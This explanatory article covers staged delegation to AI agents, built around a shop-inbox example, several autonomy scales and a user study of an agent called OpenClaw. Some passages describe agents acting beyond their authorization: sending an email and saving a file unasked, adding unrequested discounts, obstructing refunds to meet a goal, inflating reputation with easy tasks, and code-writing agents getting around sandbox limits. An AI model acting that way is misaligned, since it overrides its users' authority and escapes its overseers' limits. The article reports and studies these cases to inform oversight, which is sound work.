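# Delegating open-ended tasks to AI agents in stages

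## What it means to delegate to an agent in stages

Delegating to an AI agent in stages means giving it a small, well-described job first, then giving it more freedom in planned steps, or stages, each of which depends on how the last one went. Employers do something similar with new staff. For example, a bookkeeper usually prepares payments for some months before the owner lets them sign any. Moving the agent to a stage with more freedom widens the delegation, and moving it back narrows it.

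An agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses this one as a working definition. The tools separate an agent from a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to act on it. For example, a chatbot can help word an email, while an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out an answer and send it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

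A tool call is one use of one tool. The model produces a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as a $30 refund on a certain order. Ordinary software around the model checks the request, carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes this loop as running until it meets an exit condition, such as a finished answer, an error or a maximum number of turns. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, call the surrounding software the harness. It holds the agent's instructions, memory, passwords and approval rules, so it determines what the agent can do as much as the model does. However capable the model is, it can issue refunds only if the harness gives it access to the payment system.

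In early 2026, software engineering still made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Consumer products have since brought open-ended delegation into households. Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, takes on long-term goals such as setting up a business, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dated December 2, 2026, describes personal assistants that "can take on ongoing responsibilities". Someone who asks such an assistant to keep an eye out for apartments has delegated a task with no end date, perhaps without realizing it.

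### A shop inbox in five stages

For example, the owner of a small online shop might answer about a hundred customer messages a day. The owner connects an agent to the inbox and plans five stages, each of which keeps the permissions of the one before.

| Stage | What the agent may do unasked | What is new | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Label incoming mail | Reading customers' messages | A complaint sits under "spam" for a day |
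| 2 | Draft replies, which the owner edits and sends | Writing in the shop's name | A draft gives the wrong returns period |
| 3 | Send routine replies | Customers get the agent's words directly | A customer receives a delivery date the shop cannot meet |
| 4 | Issue refunds up to $50 | Spending the shop's money | The agent pays someone who never sent the goods back |
| 5 | "Keep customers satisfied and refunds low" | Choosing the means | Refunds become so tiresome to claim that customers give up |

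Some steps are bigger than others. Through stage 2, nothing leaves the shop until the owner sends it. From stage 3 on, the agent's mistakes affect people outside the shop, and emails can't be taken back once sent. Stages 1 to 4 each add one kind of action to the owner's list of what the agent may do, but at stage 5 the owner no longer writes that list.

### The parts of a delegation

A delegation gives an agent a goal and permission to use certain means, resources and time. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) describes one party as delegating when it builds another's action into its own plan. The delegator hands over a pair (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that α should bring about. Delegating an action always includes delegating some result. The reverse also holds, though someone who delegates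 a result may not know which action or actions they have delegated. For example, an owner who asks for low refunds has also asked for some unspecified action that lowers them.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, adds that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, so it raises the question of who answers for the outcome. For example, a customer who gets a wrong answer from a shop's agent will complain to the shop.

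An owner can widen five parts of a delegation separately, including the goal, the means and the resources. The goal can grow from sorting mail to satisfying customers, and the means from reading messages to sending them. Resources include money, computing time and data, and a limit on them can be looser than it looks. The $50 cap at stage 4 applies to each refund, so a hundred refunds could still cost the shop $5,000 in a day. Zhu and Cai warn that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to something nobody would have permitted.

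The duration of a delegation is easy to overlook because it grows without anyone deciding to extend it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a 2026 proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, defines a delegation as permissions coupled with a time interval. The right to act lapses when the interval ends, or sooner if the owner revokes it. Most people who connect an agent to an inbox set no end date. Zhu and Cai distinguish an agent's lasting memory from its lasting authority, and think the authority carries a different kind of risk because policies can change and assumptions can expire while the agent is still authorized to act. If the shop shortens its returns period in January, an agent with December's instructions will keep promising customers the old one.

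The last part is who is affected. The shop's customers never agreed to deal with an agent and do not control it. Zhu and Cai therefore separate such people from the delegator in their model and argue that they need their own ways to receive notice, object and get a remedy. If the owner lets the agent write to suppliers as well as customers, the agent's tools stay the same, but its errors can affect more people.

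A single ladder from less to more autonomy can mislead because the parts of a delegation can change independently. Zhu and Cai object that such ladders hide the variables that matter most for usefulness and risk. The five shop stages also form a ladder, and an owner who leaves stage 3 running through a two-week holiday delegates considerably more without changing stage.

### Chores and open-ended goals

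A chore is a task whose steps and result the delegator specifies in advance. An open-ended goal is an outcome that the agent chooses how to pursue, often with no fixed end. Falcone and Castelfranchi described this as the difference between "close" and "open" delegation. Tomašev and colleagues make the same distinction between atomic execution and open-ended delegation, in which the agent has authority to break down an objective and pursue sub-goals.

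The difference is one of degree. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that delegating to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, and even a mail-sorting agent must decide how to handle a message that is half complaint and half order. They also describe instructions that leave open whether to act at all, such as to do something "if it is the case", where the agent works out whether it is. Stage 3 of the shop's plan includes such an instruction, since the owner allows "routine" replies and the agent judges which messages are routine. When a furious customer asks where a parcel is, the agent has to decide whether to treat the message as a delivery question or a complaint, and its freedom at stage 3 consists largely of decisions like this.

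People leave more of a task open than they have to partly to save effort. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, the larger reason is that the delegator often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge that a full specification would need. A shop owner, for example, can't write down in advance the right response to every complaint. But a more capable and independent agent is also more likely to deliver something other than what the delegator expected. It may "over-help" by going beyond the request, as when a shop agent adds a discount code to an apology because discounts please people. Their analysis sets aside agents with goals of their own, so these conflicts arise even when the agent is only trying to be useful.

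Open-ended goals also tend to leave out most of what the delegator cares about. "Handle my travel", an example from Zhu and Cai, does not specify a spending limit, acceptable airports or whether non-refundable tickets are allowed. The shop's stage 5 has similar gaps, and its two goals conflict. Generous refunds would satisfy customers, and refusing every claim would keep refunds low, but the instruction does not define how much customer satisfaction to give up for lower refunds.

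Checking the work also gets harder. The owner can look over twenty labels in a few minutes and see which are wrong. But customer satisfaction shows up weeks later in repeat orders or bad reviews, and a customer who gives up on a refund leaves no trace in the inbox. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that tasks whose results are hard to verify call for either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight.

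### Calibrated trust

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review of automation research. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) quotes their definition, which describes trust as an attitude: a person who faces uncertainty and is vulnerable expects an agent to help them reach their goals. Over-trust leads people to rely on a system for work it is unfit to do, which the literature calls misuse. Under-trust leads to disuse, where people turn down help that would have been good. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), calibration aims to align users' trust with what a system can do.

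The goal is trust that matches the agent's capability, not more trust for its own sake. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses that calibration is a relation between trust and capability under the conditions the user actually meets, and that it shifts as the user learns. An owner therefore cannot settle on a single, permanent level of trust in an agent. The same agent may sort mail almost perfectly but judge poorly whether a customer's photograph shows a broken mug.

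*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter condition from the automation literature, under which trust counts as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the owner relies on the agent because its emails are courteous. The owner would rely just as heavily on a courteous agent that had the refund rules wrong, so even if this agent knows the rules, the trust is right only by accident. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models are prone to overconfidence when they are wrong, so the agent's apparent confidence is no better a guide.

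Trust and delegation also don't always go together. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues that delegation is rarely a single decision, noting that users may keep checking a system they trust highly if the task feels consequential or if they will have to answer for it. For someone running a shop, behavior matters most, so it is useful to define calibrated trust as reliance that matches how reliable the agent is on the task. The attitude still matters because it drives that behavior. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) reports that, of four factors in earlier research on willingness to delegate to AI (motivation, difficulty, risk and trust), trust had the strongest correlation with people's preferences.

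### The case for staging, and its price

Errors in the early stages do little harm. If the shop's agent gets 2% of cases wrong at every stage, then at stage 1 it mislabels two messages a day, which take a minute or two to fix. At stage 4, if twenty of the hundred daily messages ask for refunds, it makes a wrong decision every two or three days, each costing up to $50. At stage 5, a daily error rate no longer describes the danger well, because the agent may adopt one bad policy and apply it to every customer until somebody notices.

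Staging also produces evidence about how this agent handles this shop's mail, which no general test can supply, but gathering it takes a fair amount of mail. If an agent handles each message correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets *k* messages in a row right with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At 98%, a run of ten has about an 82% chance of being faultless, and a run of a hundred about 13%. An afternoon without errors is therefore weak evidence of reliability. A few weeks of drafts provide much more, particularly because each edit the owner makes at stage 2 records a disagreement before it has done any harm. For similar reasons, OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight of large refunds and other high-stakes actions until confidence in the agent's reliability has grown.

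As an agent's record improves, people can supervise it less. Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", in which an agent with little standing works under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while a well-proven one works with little intervention. Zhu and Cai give a more exact condition for expanding delegation, which they consider justified for the largest class of tasks on which a system can show that it is competent, stays within its authorization, provides evidence of results and side effects, and returns to a safe state when assumptions fail.

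Both are proposals, and Zhu and Cai call theirs a heuristic rather than an observed law. OpenAI's guide says that customers typically succeed more with an incremental approach than by building a fully autonomous agent at once, but it gives no figures. The case for staging rests mostly on the reasoning above, which seems sound, and much less on comparisons of staged and unstaged delegation.

Delegating in stages takes time. Reading a hundred drafts a day at a minute each takes the owner an hour and forty minutes, perhaps not much less than writing the replies. Zhu and Cai observe that requiring confirmation for every action can remove all the value of delegating. Staging is not worthwhile for small jobs. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor" below which the overhead of arranging and checking a delegation exceeds the value of the task, and a shop with five messages a day is probably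 below it.

Keeping a capable agent at a low stage also means losing the benefits of delegating more to it. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that people were giving models less latitude than the models could handle. As part of its evidence, it cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet only about one in a thousand uninterrupted stretches of work in Anthropic's coding agent lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since one measures how long a human would need and the other how long the agent ran. A 50% success rate would also be useless for answering customers, so some of the gap is ordinary caution.

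A harder problem is that evidence from one stage may not carry over to the next. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A staged plan has the same bias because the owner assigns the easy tasks first. A thousand correct labels are almost no evidence of how well the agent will decide refunds. Drafts are much better evidence of how well it will send replies on its own, because the owner has already seen what it would have sent. The evidence carries over least in the last step of the shop's plan, from stage 4 to stage 5, because an agent that has faithfully applied a $50 rule for months has never had to choose between a customer's goodwill and the refund total. While the agent is still at stage 4, the owner could have it propose what it would do at stage 5, and read those proposals for a while before letting it act on any.

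## Describing how much autonomy an agent has

A new employee or another shop would not know what the shop's owner means by "stage 3", so the owner needs a scale that other people also use to describe the agent to them. Researchers have published many scales of autonomy levels, based on how much an agent decides and does without its user. These scales measure different things, so the same agent can rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

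### Ten levels, then four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out the scale that many later ones build on. Their table ran to three pages. Later authors usually condense it to something like this:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
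3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person if asked.
9. The computer acts, and decides whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

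The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters when the owner is unavailable. Suppose the agent proposes a $30 refund while the owner is asleep. At level 5 the refund waits until the owner wakes up, but at level 6 the agent pays it because the owner hasn't objected.

A single list like this describes little of the work that comes before a decision. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. At stage 2 of the shop's plan, the agent rates high on gathering and analysis because it reads and interprets every message. It rates near the middle on deciding, because it proposes an answer that the owner may change, and low on acting, because the owner sends the email.

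Some experimental evidence supports separating the functions. In the 1999 study *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. People benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked normally. After a failure, they recovered less well if the machine had been carrying out the actions. A shop owner whose agent has issued all the refunds for six months may have the same trouble when the agent fails.

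Jamieson and Skraaning, however, are skeptical of such models. Over twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, they found that models from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, did little to predict performance. It is therefore safer to use a scale to describe who does what than to predict how well the arrangement will work.

### Five roles for the user

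Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and can be another agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user controls | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The plan, the decisions and the whole course of the work | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval |
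| L2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks and can take over the agent's share at any time | Drafts a plan, works on its own tasks in parallel, reports progress and obstacles |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, and can pause the work or ask for changes, but may be unable to take over | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
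| L4 | Approver | Says in advance which actions need approval, approves or rejects them, and supplies passwords | Plans and decides alone; contacts the user only about obstacles and consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can shut the agent off | Makes every decision and works around obstacles itself |

Feng and colleagues describe the same model, with the same tools, answering the same request at each level to show that the levels differ in more than the agent's ability. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the user finds the sources and data, while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes what the user is reading. At L2, the user might analyze the data and have the agent do the reading. When the agent reaches a paywalled article, it asks the user whether to skip it.

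L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because the agent leads the work at both. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while an L4 agent might choose a casual, bullet-pointed format and ask the user to confirm it, offering alternatives only if the user says no. The L4 user has less to do but also less reason to think about the choice. Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at L4, along with getting an agent to recognize which of its actions are consequential. They recommend L4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, and L1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise or for people who want to learn the skill themselves.

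Other researchers have begun to use these levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts them and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, included only agents at L2 or above. One author worked on both the index and the scale.

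### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy level separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on the agent's tools, so an agent that runs calculations in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency.

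A better model is therefore not in itself a reason to give an agent more freedom. If the shop's supplier upgrades the model in March, the owner can keep the agent at stage 2 and still get better drafts. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for large companies, applies the same idea by rating capability and permitted autonomy on separate five-level scales.

Some researchers use "autonomy" differently. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) ties an agent's autonomy to the complexity of the tasks it can complete. Autonomy in this sense is measured, and an owner can't reduce it by changing a setting. Both meanings are useful, but a supplier who advertises "high autonomy" could mean either that the agent can manage hard tasks alone or that it rarely asks permission.

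Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and agents could then read it.

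A certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and operating environment. Changing any of these could invalidate it, though minor changes might get a quicker review. The shop's agent would probably need a new certificate at stage 4, when it gains access to the payment system.

A buyer could not tell from the level on a certificate how much harm the agent could do. Feng and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing AI companies' safety frameworks, that an L4 agent that can generate its own revenue after one simple approval poses risks close to those of an L5 agent that needs no approval. So a buyer would also have to know what each approval allows the agent to do.

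One proposed way to determine an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and counts as L5 if its success rate reaches a threshold *T*. If not, a tester gives approvals in the next round, then gives advice, then collaborates more closely, until the agent reaches *T*. The agent's level depends on the least involvement it needed to get there.

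This test seems to measure capability as well as autonomy. A weak agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and receive a low autonomy level because it needs so much help, even though in use it would carry on without any. A certificate based on that result would understate the autonomy of an agent that particularly needs watching. It would be better to record how often the agent asks for help separately from how often it needs it.

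### Scales for workers and drivers

The Human Agency Scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks rather than agents, and its levels rise with human involvement instead of agent autonomy. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. At H3 the human and agent are equal partners and do better together than either could alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement. Different tasks suit different levels, so a higher level is not inherently better.

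Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs on this scale. H3 was the most common choice in 45.2% of the occupations. Shao and colleagues call this the level workers want, but the survey asked how much collaboration the task would need, so the answers partly reflect what workers thought AI could do at the time. AI specialists also rated the tasks and agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so two sensible people may well put the shop's complaints at different levels.

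Many people know autonomy levels from cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), often called J3016, defines six levels: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). From level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, including watching the road.

Two of the standard's rules would help with agents too. A level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole vehicle, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. A person's role depends on the system's design, not on how the person behaves, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. Similarly,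 an owner who approves refunds without reading them is still the approver.

The analogy fails for open-ended goals because driving is a single, familiar task. Even a level 5 car goes where its passenger tells it to, and the standard's definition of the driving task excludes choosing a destination. An agent told to keep customers satisfied has to choose many intermediate goals for itself. It might decide to rewrite the returns page or start offering discounts, and no driving level describes that kind of freedom.

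Below level 5, a car's designers can also limit automation to certain roads, speeds and weather. An inbox has no comparable boundary, because customers can write about anything. A car in trouble can often pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through a batch of refunds may leave some customers paid twice and others not at all.

### The shop on two scales

Feng and colleagues' levels depend on what the user does. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead defines levels by whether an agent can cause consequential effects. At A0 the agent only observes, and at A1 it can analyse and propose. At A2 it takes consequential actions only after approval, and at A3 it takes them on its own within set limits. At A4 it can also delegate to other agents.

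The table rates the new kind of work at each stage of the shop's plan on both scales. The ratings are judgments, and an owner could dispute some of them.

| Shop stage | Level by user's role | Level by consequential effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Label mail | L4: the agent labels without asking | A1: nothing leaves the shop |
| 2. Draft replies | L2: the owner edits and sends | A1: the agent only proposes |
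| 3. Send routine replies | L4: the owner sees only the exceptions | A3 |
| 4. Refund up to $50 | L4: the owner approves larger refunds | A3 |
| 5. Keep customers satisfied and refunds low | L4, or L5 if the owner can only watch | A3, or A4 if it uses other agents |

The two scales differ most at stage 1, where the agent is near the top of one and near the bottom of the other. At stage 2, the owner delegates more, but the level for the new work drops from L4 to L2. The A1 rating for labels is also open to question, because the shop could lose a customer if a complaint is mislabeled as spam.

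The last two steps may not change the rating on either scale. Stages 3 and 4 get the same ratings, although the agent spends money only in stage 4. Stage 5 can get those ratings too, although the agent now chooses its own methods. An owner who tracked only the level could therefore miss the point at which the job became open-ended.

Scales can also differ on whether asking for help indicates more autonomy or less. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places agents that send email and run commands on a computer at only L2 of a six-level scale by Mirsky. To reach L3, they would have to recognize when a task exceeds their competence and hand control to a person. Learning to ask for help at the right time would therefore raise an agent on Mirsky's scale, while an agent that consults its user more has less autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale.

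The same level name can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several scales, and "consultant" refers to the AI in the one by Morris and colleagues but to the user in the one by Feng and colleagues. A contract or company policy should therefore name the scale and describe the level in words.

### One number or many

Zhu and Cai's objection that ladders of autonomy hide important variables applies to individual actions too. At L4, an agent could send a refund or delete the shop's customer records, both with the owner's approval, but the shop may never get the records back. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and the cost of reversing it, regardless of whether a person approved it. The paper therefore keeps Feng and colleagues' levels for deciding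 who checks what, and adds a second five-level scale for what the agent can reach.

Defenders of levels can reply that an agent can have different levels for different tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues rated each function separately, and SAE International rates each feature separately. The shop's agent could work at L4 for labels and small refunds and at L2 for angry complaints, with no permission to delete records. Some products let users set different permissions for different kinds of action, and Anthropic's study of agent use scores individual tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy.

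This answers most of the objection for chores, because the owner can list the actions and think about each one. It works less well for open-ended goals, where harm can come from a pattern of actions that the owner might allow individually. For example, an agent could delay every refund by sending a polite email asking for one more photograph. To prevent this, the owner also has to set limits on results, such as how long a customer may wait for a refund.

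Separate levels are also harder to explain than a single number. If the owner needs a short description, the level for the most harmful action the agent can take is more informative than an average. A specific statement, such as "It can pay refunds of up to $50 without asking", would be even better.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by how much of a program's behavior the model controls, and argues against building agents at the highest level. At the first level, the model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths that a developer wrote, and at the third, it chooses which tool to use and what inputs to give it. At the fourth, it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new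 code and runs it.

The last step, at which an agent can write its own functions, matters most to Mitchell and colleagues' argument. Through the fourth level, developers control which functions exist, so they can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own functions may open a route that no developer thought to block. Like Zhu and Cai, Mitchell and colleagues worry that actions that look safe individually could be harmful in combination. They add that people who trust a system too much will give it more private information, which it could then leak.

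"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" reviews research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and considers how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and efficiency. For some values, such as efficiency, both benefits and risks can grow with autonomy. For safety, security and privacy, the paper concludes that risk grows. It finds no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and favors agents that leave people some control. The paper classifies risks by reasoning about them and does not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

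They also give a historical example from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

How much the argument rules out depends on the definition of full autonomy. In Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it can create and run new code. Coding agents such as Claude Code already do this, and Staufer and colleagues included Claude Code in their index because it can do general-purpose work through code. But elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a coding agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what it can reach, would not be fully autonomous as long as it could not get around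 those limits. The argument is much stronger with this second definition because it applies to agents that can get around the limits people set for them.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the counterargument that fully autonomous systems could offset human error and irrationality, or help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They answer that people should keep some control even over an artificial general intelligence. This doesn't fully answer the point about human error, since a person who can intervene can also make things worse.

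Feng and colleagues argue that when information is too complex for the user to follow, the user's involvement may introduce mistakes that the agent would have avoided. They also think full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. They accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most other cases, and their L5 includes an emergency off-switch.

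Much of the disagreement is about when a human check improves the result. In 1980, people had a second source of information and enough time to use it. An owner who sees only the agent's summary of a refund claim has no second source, so the owner's approval adds little protection. The amount at stake matters too. An agent that labels mail unsupervised has complete control of the labels but can't do much damage.

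None of the shop's five stages requires full autonomy. At stage 5, the owner can still approve refunds above $50, change the agent's instructions and stop it, so the agent stays at L4.

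## Choosing the starting stage for a task

A delegation does not have to start at the lowest stage, and one agent's tasks can start at different stages. The shop's owner might let the agent label mail on its first morning but still want to read its refund decisions months later. The choice depends partly on the agent's skill and partly on how much harm a mistake would do, since even an excellent agent will eventually make one. A mislabeled email might take the owner ten seconds to fix, while a bad refund decision could lose the shop a customer.

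### Five properties of a task

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics that affect how to delegate a task: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Some of these mainly affect whether an agent can do the job, or what it costs to run. The most useful for choosing a starting stage are reversibility, criticality (the size of the loss), contextuality (which covers privacy) and verifiability. Visibility to outsiders also matters, though the list doesn't include it separately.

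Reversibility is how fully someone can undo the effects of the work. The shop's plan moves from drafting emails in stage 2, which is reversible, to sending them to outsiders in stage 3, which is not. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on authority and liability for irreversible tasks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Singapore government's IMDA, starts with choosing suitable uses for agents. According to Fintech News Singapore, it also calls for human approval at set checkpoints, especially before irreversible actions such as payments.

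An owner can sometimes make a task more reversible. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps backups to recover from an agent's mistakes. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the paper's survey questions on permissions, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% would never allow it. But 82.2% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment.

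Privacy needs separate attention because an agent can do harm by reading data, even if it changes nothing. Almost all of these practitioners (98.1%) were more comfortable with read-only access, yet 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data and 58.9% would never give it email or other personal information. Even an agent that only labels the shop's mail has to read every customer's name, address and complaint, and the owner can't undo a leak of that information.

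The loss includes harm that is hard to price, such as a bad review. The owner can often check a result more easily when there is a right answer. For example, comparing a delivery date with the courier's website takes seconds. Whether an apology is warm enough is a matter of taste. Tomašev and colleagues expect subjective tasks like writing one to need rounds of feedback from a person, so such tasks should start as drafts.

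*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses "externality" to mean whether an action affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. Externality is different from reversibility. If the agent lists a $40 mug at $4, the owner can correct the price in a minute, but customers who have already ordered the mug will still expect to get it for $4.

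Yan also had 35 people without software backgrounds choose a standing rule for each of four kinds of action. They could allow it, forbid it or have the agent ask. For spending money, 31 people chose "ask", compared with 31 for sending or publishing, 29 for deleting and 23 for reading private data. Ten people chose "never" for reading private data, which made up most of the "never" choices across the four kinds of action.

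The table applies the five properties to some of the shop's tasks. The entries are judgments, and a shop with better backups or less forgiving customers would fill in the table differently.

| Task | Can the owner undo it? | Who sees it? | Likely loss from a mistake | Private data needed | Ease of checking | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label mail | Yes | Nobody outside | A late reply | All incoming mail | A glance | Agent acts alone |
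| Answer "Where is my parcel?" | No | One customer | Annoyance | Name, address, order | Seconds | Drafts for a few weeks, then sending |
| Answer an angry complaint | No | One customer, or many if they post it | A customer, a bad review | The whole exchange | Hard, since tone matters | Drafts |
| Refund up to $50 | Rarely | One customer | Up to $50 | Order and payment records | Minutes | Agent proposes, owner pays |
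| Change a price on the website | Yes, apart from sales already made | Everyone | Goods sold too cheaply | None | Seconds | Agent proposes |
| Delete old customer records | Only from a backup | Nobody at first | Missing orders and tax records | All of them | Hard, since gaps are easy to miss | Agent lists them, owner deletes |

### Twenty students and an unexpected email

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how users' trust changes with these properties. They chose 20 computer science undergraduates from 64 Virginia Tech students who answered a screening survey. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages from the user's own computer.

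Each student spent 25 to 30 minutes on the same five tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. OpenClaw found a tuition deadline in a folder of files, then wrote and sent an email to a professor asking for clarification. Next it compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and identified which version of an assignment to submit and whether anything was missing. After each task the students rated seven things from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

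| Task | Success | Trust | Supervision needed | Usefulness | Transparency | Wish for approval | Need to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.05 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.10 | 4.35 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 3.75 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
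| Check a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.35 | 4.25 | 3.70 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Trust was significantly lower for the email than for every other task except the schedule, and the wish for approval was significantly higher than for all four other tasks. Supervision, transparency and the need to verify did not differ reliably between tasks.

Pochampally and colleagues had rated the submission check as the task with the highest stakes, because handing in the wrong file could cost a student a grade. Yet participants trusted the agent with it about as much as with the low-stakes tasks, and their wish for approval was weakest there. The researchers conclude that high stakes alone don't explain the reaction to the email, and suggest that it came from the combination of irreversibility and visibility to others. Their design classed both tasks as irreversible, but OpenClaw took the final step itself only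 in the email task. In the submission check, it identified the file and left the student to submit it.

They call the students' reaction delegation regret, which is a user's regret that the agent acted beyond what they would have authorized, even if it did the work well. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review. The regret extended beyond email, as eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without mentioning it.

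Delegation regret differs from disappointment at a wrong result and from automation surprise, a term from research on airline cockpits for confusion about what an automated system has done. It also has a different remedy. A preview would have satisfied a student who wanted to see the email first, but a better email would not have. Of the 20, 15 asked for better previews.

The evidence for regret as a separate reaction is weaker than those counts suggest. The students were answering a question about the most confusing or risky aspect of the task, which makes people more likely to name a worry. The researchers inferred regret from comments because no rating measured it directly. The email also got the lowest success rating, so poorer work may explain part of the drop in trust. Still, most students objected to the email even though they thought it was adequate or good.

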